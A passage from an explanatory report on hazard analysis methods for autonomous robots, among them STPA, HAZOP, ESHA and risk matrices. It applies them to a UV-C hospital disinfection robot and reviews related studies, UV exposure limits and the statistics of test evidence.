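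For the ward robot, the designer's command would be the reward, and the feedback would be the test results. The unsafe action is to provide a reward whose time penalty ends when the robot stops. The loss scenario could be that the acceptance test ended at 95% coverage, so the designer never found out about the last three cells. The resulting constraint is that tests must continue until the robot has treated every listed cell or given up.

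DeepSTPA also covers the layers inside a neural network. One of its unsafe control actions is a setting that makes a layer extract too little information from its input. This part is less convincing because its safety requirements include varying the training data and balancing exploration against known good actions. That is standard advice for many training projects, and it would not explain why a policy skips cell 42.

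Qi and colleagues tested DeepSTPA on an automatic emergency braking system that used reinforcement learning. They rated DeepSTPA's hazard identification as comprehensive and ordinary STPA's as partial, but they rated DeepSTPA's cost and complexity as high and STPA's as low. These ratings are weak evidence of how many extra hazards a typical team would find, because the researchers were judging their own method and took the STPA baseline from another team's paper.

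### Testing a learned policy in phases

Even with the designer in the control structure, nobody can tell from a learned policy's parameters why it acts as it does. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) look for loss scenarios by experiment instead. They divide the robot's mission into phases, test the trained policy in each phase, and disturb the conditions to see when the policy fails. They still train the policy on the whole mission so that it can learn behaviour that links the phases.

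Their example is a simulated drone that delivers a package through a forest. They trained it for 20 million time steps and divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance, in which the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach the same distance on the other side.

With one tree, the drone succeeded in 100% of runs in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second (m/s). Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers plotted 20 runs for each of three conditions, so the confidence intervals for these percentages are wide, but a drop from 100% to 55% is unlikely to be due to chance.

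Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 m/s if the obstacles stay the same size. This seems generous, as the drone failed in 5% of runs at that wind speed. In still air, 100% of runs counted as successes, including those in which the drone came closer to obstacles than the required minimum of 0.25 metres. The researchers list a violation of that distance as a hazard. A ward robot's test would have the same weakness if it counted completed runs and ignored the doses.

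The researchers attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They then added training stages with wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but they did not report the results, so it is unknown whether the retraining made the drone safer. The mower policy described earlier became slower after extra training, so retraining does not guarantee an improvement.

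A floor robot has no wind to deal with, so none of the percentages carry over, but the procedure does. Senczyszyn and colleagues also suggest disturbances that suit an indoor robot better, such as sensor noise, delayed readings and blocking up to half the field of view. A test plan for the ward could look like this:

| Phase | Disturbance | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to a cell | A chair in the way, a reflection in the lidar data | Distance between the true and intended positions |
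| Treat the cell | A faded lamp, a bedside table moved into shadow | Dose on each listed surface |
| Choose the next cell | Low battery, a wrongly marked cell | Listed cells still below their dose |
| End the run | One untreated cell at the end of a long corridor | Whether the robot treats it |

Separate tests can miss errors that build up over a run, such as the extra five seconds in every cell described earlier. The ward robot therefore also needs tests of whole runs. These need a simulator that records the true dose, because a missed surface is much harder to see than a drone hitting a tree.

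The drone study doesn't test dwelling too long. In its table of unsafe control actions, the entry for actions that end too soon or last too long describes an avoidance manoeuvre that is too weak. Leveson and Thomas would put that under commands that are unsafe when provided. The method could still detect an overstay, but only if someone added a limit on time spent and measured against it.

### A disinfection robot in the home

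Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues (2023) tried STPA on a collaborative robot and an autonomous mobile robot in *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot*, because real-world examples were still hard to find. *Analysing the Safety and Security of a UV-C Disinfection Robot* (Nurchalifah, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) is closer to the ward case because it covers a disinfection robot, though one used in homes.

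They used a variant of STPA that covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. *STPA-SafeSec* introduced this variant and uses a power grid example to show how weaknesses in computer security can affect physical safety. In the ward, an attacker who changed the map of treated cells could cause the same miss as the visitor's chair. The constraint against marking a cell as treated without evidence of its dose would help in both cases, unless the attacker could also fake the evidence.

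Nurchalifah and colleagues mainly address how to record STPA analyses. Engineers usually keep these analyses in long documents and tables, which are hard to check and update. The researchers stored theirs as a knowledge graph, a network in which labelled links connect related items, so they could search it automatically for hazardous scenarios and gaps in the analysis.

This would be useful for a robot whose software changes often. If the ward robot's manufacturer changed how the software marks cells, a search could find every scenario that depends on the marks. It could also find unsafe control actions that have no scenario. But a search covers only what people have entered, so it would miss the visitor's chair if nobody had thought of it.

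### Long lists without a ranking

Critics object that STPA produces more results than a team can use. Berger, who recommends the method, acknowledges that it can yield hundreds or thousands of unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and has no built-in way to rank them. Lesage reports an "explosion" in the number of actions and causes, and adds that there is no criterion for when the list is complete. Leveson and Thomas claim that their four types of unsafe control action provably cover every way a command can be unsafe, but an analyst can still overlook a situation in which a command would be unsafe.

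Language models could make the lists even longer. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with an STPA of an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. With the model's help, they analysed all the losses in a few minutes for less than 2 US dollars, and then merged the hazards into 50. Some of the hazards were useful and ones the researchers had not expected, such as the app recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas.

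Fifty is still at least five times the handbook's recommended maximum. One of the fifty, that the system lacks a central monitoring dashboard, describes a missing safeguard rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable, and they warn that developers may rely too much on the model or do a superficial job. Their position paper has one worked example, so it doesn't show whether a team finds more of the important hazards with a language model than without one. Newer models would probably make better suggestions, but someone who knows the ward would still have to judge them.

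Leveson and Thomas address the lack of ranking by ranking the losses. Every result traces back to one or more losses, so it can take its priority from them. This would put an infection above a late opening. But it doesn't help much within the ward's most serious category, because five of the six rows in the table of unsafe control actions can lead to an infection.

Berger describes a more detailed solution that borrows the risk priority number (RPN) from FMEA. The team rates each factor from 1 to 5 and calculates

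RPN of an unsafe control action = severity × time to respond × knowledge

RPN of a loss scenario = RPN of its unsafe control action × likelihood × knowledge

A high rating for time means the loss follows quickly, and a high rating for knowledge means the analysts know little about the action or scenario. Teams can drop unsafe actions with low scores before writing any scenarios.

The time factor could mislead a ward team. Suppose they give a missed area at a bedside 5 for severity, 1 for time, because hours remain before the ward opens, and 3 for knowledge. Its RPN is 15. Turning on the lamp while a person is present might get 4, 5 and 1 on the same factors, for an RPN of 20. The miss ranks lower because there is plenty of time to respond, but nobody will respond if the report lists the run as complete. The team should instead rate the time that remains after someone is likely to notice the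 problem. The method also multiplies ranks as if they were quantities, a weakness it shares with the ordinary RPN. Berger found that the method shifted work towards estimating the ratings without reducing the total, though the ranking was useful when the results went into design decisions.

A ward team can shorten the analysis by describing situations in general terms. The policy has three commands, and each can be unsafe in four ways. With the ten site conditions assumed earlier, that makes 120 combinations to check. Checking each of the 60 cells separately would raise the total to 7,200, but the description "a listed cell below its dose" covers all the cells at once.

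The team can also group the scenarios by the constraint that would prevent them. The chair, the curtain, the cabinet and the faded lamp have different causes, but an independent dose measurement at the bedside table would reveal a missed dose in all four cases. A list of 200 scenarios may therefore lead to only a few design changes, and it is sensible to start with those that address the most scenarios with serious losses. Grouping doesn't show how often a chair blocks the way or a lamp fades, so a manufacturer with money for only one change would still need to estimate how likely the scenarios are.

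## Guide words, site surveys and how the methods compare

Engineers were using prompts like STPA's four types of unsafe control action long before STPA. By the 1970s, the chemical industry had developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team combines something the plant is meant to do with each of a fixed list of guide words. For example, "more" applied to temperature gives a temperature that is too high, and "reverse" applied to flow gives a product that flows backwards. For each combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, consequences and safeguards.

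### HAZOP applied to one cell

The international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, lists eleven guide words. The table applies them to one function of the ward robot, "treat this cell for 30 seconds".

| Guide word | What happens | Example in the ward |
|---|---|---|
| No | The cell gets no light | A drawn curtain hides it: a miss |
| More | The cell gets more than 60 seconds | A trolley blocks the way out: dwelling too long |
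| Less | The cell gets less than 30 seconds | The battery runs out |
| As well as | The light also reaches something else | It falls on a device that UV-C degrades |
| Part of | Only some surfaces get their dose | The bedside table is in shadow |
| Reverse | The cell ends up dirtier | The wheels carry microbes in from a spill |
| Other than | A different cell gets the light | The robot treats cell 41 twice |
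| Early | Treatment starts too soon | Someone is still in the ward |
| Late | Treatment starts too late | The ward is about to open |
| Before | Treatment comes before another step | Nobody has wiped off the dirt yet |
| After | Treatment comes after another step | The robot does the corridor first and has no charge left |

Both failures appear in the first two rows. An analyst can write these rows without knowing whether a programmer or a training program produced the policy. This avoids part of the difficulty FMEA has with a policy that has no parts to list. The causes are still just as hard to find, because nothing in the phrase "no light in cell 42" points to a curtain.

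Analysts don't always interpret guide words in the same way. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, print a sample HAZOP table in which "as well as" applied to time means missing actions and "part of" means extra actions. These look reversed, but a team that works through both words will still consider both problems. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, it doesn't matter which word leads the team to a hazard.

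A more serious gap is that all eleven rows describe a single run, so a cell missed once and a cell missed for a month both fall under "no". To separate them, the team has to include a frequency in the function, such as "treat every listed cell every night". "Less" then also covers a cell that gets its dose on too few nights. The frequency is easy to forget. When an analyst applied HAZOP-UML to an industrial robot, the guide word for a message sent less often than intended went unused because the diagrams specified no frequencies.

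### HAZOP-UML on a walking aid

A HAZOP is limited by the list of functions and conditions that the team examines. HAZOP-UML, from the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, takes this list from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing systems. The diagrams show the robot's tasks, the conditions that must hold before, during and after each task, and the messages between robot and user. The analyst applies guide words to every condition and message.

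The paper's main example is MIRAS, a robotic walking frame that helps patients to stand up, walk and sit down. Before it helps a patient stand, its battery must have enough charge to lift them and help them sit down again later. Under the guide word "No", this condition is not met, and the robot starts with too little charge and stops partway, so the patient may fall. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption beforehand and relying on the lower bound of the charge estimate. The ward robot would similarly need enough charge for all 60 cells, and under "No" it would leave the last cells untreated.

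MIRAS also had a preliminary hazard analysis (PHA), an early list of hazards that a safety analyst and robotics experts compiled in a workshop. The PHA found 6 of the 16 hazards on the final list, whereas HAZOP-UML found all 16. One of the ten hazards the PHA missed, that the robot could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency, is clearly relevant. But the laboratory that developed HAZOP-UML also trained the analyst and ran the comparison. It reports that HAZOP-UML took less than half a person-month but gives no figure for the PHA, so the extra hazards may partly reflect extra time.

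The diagrams also leave out the robot's surroundings. According to the paper, a scenario could unfold differently in poor light, but neither the diagrams nor the HAZOP tables record such conditions. They would also omit a drawn curtain in the ward.

### Starting from the site

Dogramadzi and her colleagues at Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into this problem in 2011, when they analysed a design for a robot waiter. They used SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a version of HAZOP for computer systems from the University of York. Analysts using SHARD consider what happens if a service is missing (omission), unwanted (commission), early or late, or if a value is wrong. An impossible value is a "coarse" error. If the ward robot reported 61 treated cells out of 60, software could reject the number. A possible but incorrect value, such as a report of 60 out of 60 when cell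 42 got no light, is a "subtle" error and is much harder to catch.

Over six sessions, the team applied these words to the waiter's tasks, such as picking up a drink. The words worked well for finding internal errors, such as a gripper that fails to hold a cup firmly. But the team kept returning to what else might be in the room. A waiter that moves too fast could knock over a chair or hit a child, and how serious the collision is depends on which it hits. The guide words did not prompt the team to consider either. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that such word lists look complete and could lead a manufacturer to believe its analysis is complete too.

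An alternative, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA), starts with what is present at the site. The analyst lists background features (areas, floor surfaces, doors, light and temperature), then objects, then agents, meaning anything that moves with a purpose, such as people, animals and other machines. The analyst sorts objects by the shape the robot's sensors detect: a point, a line, a surface or a volume. For each item, the analyst asks how the robot might interact with it, what could go wrong and what would prevent harm. The robot's task is only context, so the list can include encounters that nobody designed for.

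A survey of the example ward might include these entries:

| Class | What is there at night | Encounter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor surface | Water left from mopping | The wheels slip and the position estimate shifts | The robot treats the wrong cell |
| Line | A power cable | The robot turns back | It misses the cells beyond |
| Surface | A drawn curtain | The detector takes it for a wall | It misses cell 42 |
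| Movable volume | A linen trolley | The robot keeps trying to get past | It dwells too long |
| Other robot | A floor scrubber in a doorway | Each robot waits for the other | It dwells too long and misses the next room |
| Person | A nurse fetching a forgotten phone | She walks into the light | UV-C exposure |

The floor scrubber shows the benefit of starting from the site. A description of the disinfection task would have no reason to mention it.

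### The Bristol trials

The Bristol team first tried ESHA with outsiders at a workshop in September 2011, where a group of four spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. By considering only the floor, they concluded that the robot could slip on water or broken glass, or lose track of its position. They suggested recalibrating the position whenever the robot stops. They classed slipping as a hazard and losing position as a loss of function. The second classification is reasonable for a waiter, which might bring a drink to the wrong table, but in the ward a robot that loses its position can leave a bedside table untreated.

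Another group considered a search-and-rescue robot and listed burning rooms and the edges of vertical drops as hazards. They suggested ways to prevent a fall, including hooks on the back of the robot and an explosive bolt to secure it. Nobody involved in the rescue studies had enough experience of such operations to judge the hazards with confidence.

The most extensive trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. One worksheet covered a staircase, where the robot might mistake the stairs for a wall, fall down them, or stay in one spot with its wheels spinning, which could burn someone who touched the wheels. The task of guiding a resident to a destination would not suggest this last hazard, which is a form of dwelling too long.

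The student brainstormed the list of site features without surveying a care home. The list includes pets, spilt beads, full-height mirrors and children playing with the robot, but no curtains. An evening visit to the bedrooms would probably have added curtains. The classes prompt an analyst to look for surfaces but can't identify the specific items, so a ward team should survey the site in person after visiting hours.

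ESHA was also hard to use without help. The waiter group needed guidance from the developers and did not consider one column of the worksheet. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that nobody had proved the classes complete and that people had so far used the method only on small or partial problems. Most participants were researchers and students, not safety practitioners. Their feedback was generally positive but anecdotal.

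Harper and Caleb-Solly also suggest using the survey to decide what training data a learned component needs. If the examples systematically leave something out, the trained system will likely have the same gap. In the ward, developers would use the curtain entry as a reason to collect images of drawn curtains for the detector, and they could also turn it into a simulation test. This is a strong reason to do the survey before training, since adding the images later would mean retraining and rechecking the detector.

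### SHARD and STPA on a mammography robot

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) applied a combination of two methods to MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms. The arms hold patients with little upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray, because radiation prevents staff from doing so. The researchers worked with radiographers, roboticists and patient representatives to divide the procedure into eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

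They applied SHARD to every action and decision in these steps, using a version that merges coarse and subtle errors into one guide word, "value". Many of the problems concerned timing. The arms could start to move before the system had confirmed the patient's posture, or the radiographer could trigger the X-ray before the patient was still. If the system detected a fault late, the patient could be stuck in an uncomfortable position, much as the ward robot can be stuck in a cell. The researchers responded with time limits on fault detection and clear steps for recovery.

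The analysis used STPA only for unsafe actions by people. For example, a radiographer might approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins, or a patient might move before the arms have returned to rest. The analysis also identified seven errors that could happen at any step, including trusting the automation too much. Staff trust the ward robot too much in the same way when they skip the wipe because it reported a complete run.

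The results changed the design requirements. Originally, the robot had to respond to the radiographer within one second. Now it must first confirm that the patient is ready and the posture valid, and the one-second limit applies only after that. A new requirement is that the system recheck the situation after any interruption. For the ward robot, this could mean confirming its position and the dose already delivered whenever it resumes after switching off the lamp for a passer-by.

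Stefanakos and colleagues deliberately left the technical faults from SHARD out of the STPA. This was a sensible division of work, but the study can't show whether STPA alone would have found those faults. The changed requirements are good evidence that the analysis influenced the design, but only use or testing could show whether they make patients safer.

### Four methods in one day

Direct comparisons of the methods are rare. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues searched across several industries and found more than 600 papers, of which they kept only 20. They then ran their own comparison at the University of Queensland, with three one-day workshops of eight or nine people from the mining industry. The workshops covered self-driving haul trucks, automated underground coal cutting and a remotely operated coal plant.

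Each group tried a PHA, FMECA (FMEA with an added rating of how critical each failure is), STPA and SAfER (Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience). SAfER examines how people might really make a decision. They might follow the procedure, reason it through, react to a cue, copy colleagues, act on habit, guess or avoid the task. A team applying it to the ward's morning report would consider a nurse who looks only for a green tick, or one who skips the wipe because everyone else does. Either habit could let a repeated miss go unnoticed for months.

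Participants found the PHA easy to use and the most useful for identifying threats. They considered SAfER the best for judging the size of impacts and suggesting what to do next, and the most effective overall. Hassall and colleagues conclude that no single method was enough. They suggest further work on a hybrid that would start with an STPA-style diagram of people and machines. It would then use a PHA for an existing system, or an FMECA based on STPA for a new one, and finish with SAfER.

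The timetable makes it hard to attribute these results to the methods. Each method got about 75 minutes, including the introduction. The PHA always came first, when people were fresh and had not yet discussed the mine. STPA always came last, starting at 2:15 pm, after the group had analysed the same system three times. STPA also needs a model of the whole control structure before it produces any results, so 75 minutes probably puts it at a disadvantage. Changing the order between workshops would have helped separate the effect of the method from that of the time of day.

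The mines were also hypothetical, and much of the evidence is participants' opinion. Opinions matter, because a team is unlikely to keep using a method it dislikes, but they can't reveal hazards that all the participants overlooked.

### What a count of hazards can prove

The three projects in the HAZOP-UML paper show that a hazard count is only loosely tied to the work behind it, even though counting looks more objective than asking for opinions. A different analyst worked on each project. The table adds up the deviations for the task conditions and the messages. A deviation is "interpreted" if the analyst could give it a concrete meaning.

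| Robot | Deviations considered | Interpreted | Hazards listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot with an arm, for workshops (PHRIENDS) | 1,694 | 768 | 21 |
| Walking aid (MIRAS) | 993 | 297 | 16 |
| Mobile robot with an arm, for factories (SAPHARI) | 2,520 | 152 | 28 |

The PHRIENDS analyst interpreted 45% of the deviations and the SAPHARI analyst only 6%, yet the SAPHARI list of hazards is longer. Judging thoroughness by the number of interpreted deviations would therefore rank the two analyses in the opposite order from counting hazards. The robots and their tasks were not identical, so differences between the analysts may explain only part of the contrast.

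The wording of the hazards also changes the count. Four of the 16 hazards for the walking aid are patient falls: a fall the robot causes, a fall it does not cause, a fall with a missing or late alarm, and a fall from the robot's seat. Merging them would reduce the total to 13 without making the analysis worse. The paper attributes this problem to the vague definition of a hazard, which can cover both a cause and its consequence. A ward team could list "untreated surface" as one hazard or as 60, one for each cell.

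Even a carefully worded list can't show what share of all hazards the team has found, because nobody has the full list. Two teams can estimate the total by working independently and comparing their results, as biologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain.

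This estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams don't share blind spots, and neither is likely. If both teams visit the ward only by day, both will probably miss the curtain, and the estimate will be too low. The formula also fails when the two teams look for different things. For the Bristol search-and-rescue robot, an FMEA of remote-controlled driving found that an operator might send the robot somewhere its obstacle avoidance would not let it go. The site survey found fires and vertical drops, so the two methods had no hazards in common and the formula would divide by zero.

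The emergency that the MIRAS workshop overlooked shows that a PHA can miss a serious problem, regardless of the two hazard counts. It doesn't show that PHAs usually do, or that another team would have overlooked the same emergency.

A better comparison would use a ward with known problems, such as the curtain, the steel cabinet, the visitor's chair and the reward that makes a distant cell not worth visiting. Each team would use one method, with several teams per method so that one good analyst could not decide the result. All teams would get the same amount of time, and the researchers would count the known problems each team found. The score would still cover only the problems that the researchers had thought of.

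## Rating severity and likelihood when behaviour is learned

A team that has found the curtain, the steel cabinet and the visitor's chair still has to decide which to deal with first. A risk matrix helps by assigning a priority to each pair of severity and likelihood ratings. The one below is constructed for the example ward, and its columns give the chance of harm per night.

| Severity | Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | Above 1 in 100 |
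|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Medium | High | High |
| Serious injury or infection | Low | Medium | High |
| Minor injury | Low | Low | Medium |
| Extra work only | Low | Low | Low |

A High rating could mean that the hospital doesn't run the robot until someone has reduced the risk, and a Medium rating could mean that someone has to justify leaving the risk as it is. Unlike the risk priority number (RPN), the matrix doesn't multiply ranks, so a possible death can't get the same rating as some extra cleaning.

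The bands are wide, however, so a serious infection expected once in 110 nights gets the same Medium rating as one expected once in 9,000. Teams are also tempted to use the left-hand column, because claiming a likelihood of less than 1 in 10,000 lowers the rating of a possible death from High to Medium, but that claim is very hard to support for a learned policy.

### The same stay in three places

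Suppose the ward robot gets stuck for 300 seconds with its lamp on. In an empty, locked room, the only result is nine untreated cells elsewhere, which may just mean extra work for a cleaner.

If a patient is asleep in a chair a metre away, unnoticed when the ward closed, the same 300-second dwell could injure the patient's eyes and skin. If the robot dwells in front of a fire exit, the main danger is that its body could delay people trying to escape. That delay could kill someone, but only if a fire breaks out during those five minutes.

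The policy may do the same thing in all three places, but the consequences differ, so "dwelling too long" can't have one severity rating. A separate row for each kind of place where the consequences differ is more useful than rating every overstay by the worst place, which would count a stay in a locked storeroom as a possible death. It also helps to check these rows whenever the hospital moves beds or changes an escape route.

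### How long a person may stay near the lamp

For UV-C light, part of the severity rating can be calculated. The most widely used limits come from the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP) and the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH). Both set a daily limit of 3 mJ/cm² of effective dose, according to *Potential harm to the skin from unfiltered krypton chloride*, a study of a different type of UV-C lamp. Effective dose weights each wavelength by how harmful it is.

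SLAC's *Exposure Limits, Hazard Evaluation, and Risk Group Classification* (2024), the rules of a US accelerator laboratory for its own workers, gives the calculation for a lamp with a single wavelength:

E × S × t < 3 mJ/cm²

Here E is the irradiance, S is the weight for that wavelength and t is the exposure time in seconds. Most germicidal mercury lamps emit mainly at 254 nanometres. For this wavelength, slides from the US Department of Energy (2021) give ACGIH's limit as an unweighted dose of 6.0 mJ/cm² over eight hours, which corresponds to S = 0.5. This limit is based on the risk to the eyes.

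The example lamp delivers 1 mW/cm² at 1 metre, so a person there reaches the limit in 6 seconds. The table assumes a clear line to the lamp and irradiance that falls with the square of the distance.

| Distance | Irradiance (mW/cm²) | Permitted time per day | Dose in 300 seconds (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 | 6 s | 300 |
| 2 m | 0.25 | 24 s | 75 |
| 3 m | 0.11 | 54 s | 33 |
| 7 m | 0.02 | 294 s | 6.1 |

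The sleeping patient would receive 50 times the daily limit. A normal 30-second stop at that distance would give five times the limit. Someone hurrying to the fire exit who spends 2 seconds about a metre from the lamp would receive a third of the limit. Exposures on the same day add up, so three such trips would reach the limit.

An overstay can put the same lamp in a higher risk group. SLAC sorts UV sources into four risk groups by the longest credible exposure, which for the eyes is typically measured 50 centimetres away. At that distance, the example lamp's effective irradiance would be about 2 mW/cm². A 30-second stop gives 60 mJ/cm², which is below the 90 mJ/cm² ceiling for group 2, whose lamps generally pose no realistic hazard. A 300-second stay gives 600 mJ/cm² and puts the lamp in group 3, where even a brief exposure can be hazardous. The analyst therefore has to decide whether an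 overstay is credible before classifying the lamp.

The limit is low enough that healthy workers can receive that dose every working day without harm, so exceeding it won't necessarily cause an injury. But a patient taking a drug that makes the skin sensitive to light may be less well protected.

The figures can also change, so an analysis should name the edition of the limit it uses. ACGIH revised its weights in 2022, and they now differ from ICNIRP's and, at some wavelengths, between eyes and skin. ICNIRP (2025) is reviewing the long-term effects of UV on both, and the revised edition of ISO's *UV-C Devices* (2026), a standard on permissible human exposure, has reached its final draft.

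### Splitting likelihood into three parts

A robot can dwell too long on many nights without hurting anyone. An injury also requires someone to be close enough and to fail to get away in time. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division for robots on construction sites, rating each risk by the severity of the injury, how often and how long people are exposed, the probability that the dangerous event occurs, and the possibility of avoiding the harm.

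For the ward, the chance of an injury per night is

P(overstay) × P(someone is near, given an overstay) × P(they don't get away, given both)

Suppose the robot dwells too long on 1 night in 100. During 1 in 20 of these stays, someone is close enough to exceed the limit, and half of these people don't leave in time. The injury rate is then 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000 nights. At that rate, one ward would have an injury about every 11 years, and 100 such wards would have about nine a year.

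The chance that someone is nearby has to be estimated given an overstay, because a person standing in the robot's way can cause it to dwell. An analyst might instead take the figure of 1 in 20 from the door log, which shows how often people enter the ward at night, but multiplying that average by the overstay rate would understate the risk. If people in the way cause a fifth of overstays, and someone is nearby in 1 in 20 of the rest, the total chance of having someone nearby is 24%, and the expected injury rate rises to about 1 in 830 nights.

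People are also poor at avoiding UV-C, because it is invisible and the pain usually starts hours later. By comparison, people typically look away from a bright visible lamp within about a quarter of a second, according to SLAC. A value of half may therefore be too optimistic for visitors who have never heard of the robot.

For a missed bedside table, by contrast, exposure is almost certain because the next patient will touch the table, and avoiding the harm is unlikely if the log marks the cell as treated. The calculation also depends on the chance that touching the table causes an infection, which varies between patients and microbes.

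Belzile and colleagues collect the information for their ratings through questionnaires, interviews and site visits. In a hospital, asking the night nurses when people return for forgotten phones would probably improve the exposure estimate more than another week of robot tests.

### What a clean test record supports

The chance of an overstay has to come from somewhere, and the obvious source is testing. Suppose the robot fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper limit, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

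p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this, a record as clean as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean runs, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A robot that fails on one night in eight would still succeed on twenty nights out of twenty about 7% of the time, so a perfect record over twenty runs is weaker evidence than it looks. Robot studies often use samples of this size, such as the 20 drone runs plotted for each condition in the RL-STPA study.

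To support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, one robot would need to work every night for about 82 years, or 30,000 runs, without a failure. A single failure in those runs would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the team would need about 17,000 more runs without a failure to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Stopping the test when the results look favourable, or dismissing the failure as a fluke, would make the calculation invalid.

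Splitting the likelihood into parts makes testing more practical. In the ward calculation, the policy only has to keep overstays below 1 in 100 runs, and showing this takes about 300 runs without an overstay. The team can estimate the rest of the likelihood, which depends on people, from door logs and observation. The split only helps if the team has accounted for the link between overstays and people standing in the way.

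Simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. It can provide 30,000 runs in a short time, but those runs measure only how often the policy fails in the simulator. If the simulated ward has no curtains, the runs can't be used to estimate the real failure rate on nights when a curtain is drawn.

### When runs are not independent

The formula assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the conditions the robot will meet. This assumption can be badly wrong for a learned policy that stays fixed. The steel cabinet, for example, causes a miss every night in one ward and never in the others.

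Suppose a manufacturer has recorded 3,000 nights without a problem, 300 in each of ten wards. Treating the nights as independent gives an upper limit of 0.1% of nights. But for a problem that is either always present in a ward or never, the manufacturer has only ten observations, and the upper limit is 26% of wards. Testing for one night in each of 30 new wards would lower this limit, but another year in the same ten wards would not.

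A new site can weaken the old figure even if it looks similar. Suppose none of the 3,000 nights involved a drawn curtain, and nurses in the new ward leave one drawn on 1 night in 10. The old record supports a limit of 0.1% for the other nights, but provides no limit for these. In the worst case, the robot fails on every night with a curtain, and the overall upper limit becomes

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10%

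This is a hundred times the old limit. The robot may handle drawn curtains well, but the old tests can't show whether it does. Ten or twenty runs with drawn curtains would therefore be more informative than another thousand without them.

Retraining causes a different problem, because it changes the policy that passed the tests. Engineers can run the old and new policies on situations from old logs and count how often their actions differ. If the actions never differ, the old record is still good evidence for those situations, but even one changed turn can lead the robot into positions that the logs don't contain.

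The estimates about people change less when the robot is retrained. Nurses return for their phones just as often after a software update, unless the new version treats the cells near the door earlier in the evening.

Frequent updates leave little time to collect evidence on each policy. A fleet of 100 robots with a new policy every month gets about 3,000 nights per version. Even if all these nights were independent and free of incidents, the manufacturer could not show a limit of 0.1% until the day it replaced the policy.

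### UV-C robots on strawberry farms

Strawberry growers use UV-C robots against powdery mildew, a fungal disease. The robots work at night in polytunnels (long plastic-covered tunnels) and treat the crop about once a week. Keeping people out with a fence or locked door is harder there than in a hospital, so workers, visitors and children may come close to the robots. Two research groups have analysed this case in unusual detail.

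The MeSAPro project at the University of Lincoln ran from 2020 to 2022, according to its laboratory, L-CAS. It used the Thorvald robot, which straddles the raised tables where the strawberries grow and directs the light inwards. Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, list the failures that could injure someone. These are the ones that apply to UV-C treatment inside a polytunnel:

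| Situation | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person approaches from the front, along the row | The robot doesn't detect them beyond 7 m | No alert warns them |
| A person approaches from the front, along the row | The robot doesn't detect them in time within 7 m | The lamp stays on |
| A person approaches from the side while the robot is at the end of a row | The robot detects them only within 3.6 m | The lamp goes off too late |
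| An untrained person approaches | They don't understand the alerts | They keep walking towards the robot |
| A collision is about to happen | The robot doesn't detect the contact | It keeps moving after the collision |

The project's 2021 technical report also rated severity and occurrence, giving the approach from the side "critical" and "probable", which would be High in most risk matrices. The robot moves sideways when it changes rows, and it can't detect what is in that direction because of where its sensors are.

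Guevara and colleagues require the robot to stop treatment if anyone comes within 7 metres, even in the next row. The MeSAPro robot also switches its lamp off when it halts. This protects the person and partly protects the crop, because the UV-C dose is calibrated for a moving robot. A halted robot with its lamp on would dwell too long on the same few plants.

They then built a model in which the robot and the people move between states, such as "treating a row" or "approaching", with set probabilities. A program called PRISM calculates how the likelihood of injury changes as each safety component becomes less reliable. The main finding was that a robot with a robust system for detecting people could still harm those who had not learned how to behave around it. This finding depends partly on the pessimistic assumption that untrained people in a polytunnel always keep walking towards the robot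 until they realise the danger.

The study by Guevara and colleagues is theoretical. They count an injury as soon as a person is within 7 metres of a robot that is still treating plants, but acknowledge that a real injury would require a long enough exposure. With the example ward lamp, a person at 7 metres would reach the daily limit after almost five minutes.

### The model by Adam and colleagues

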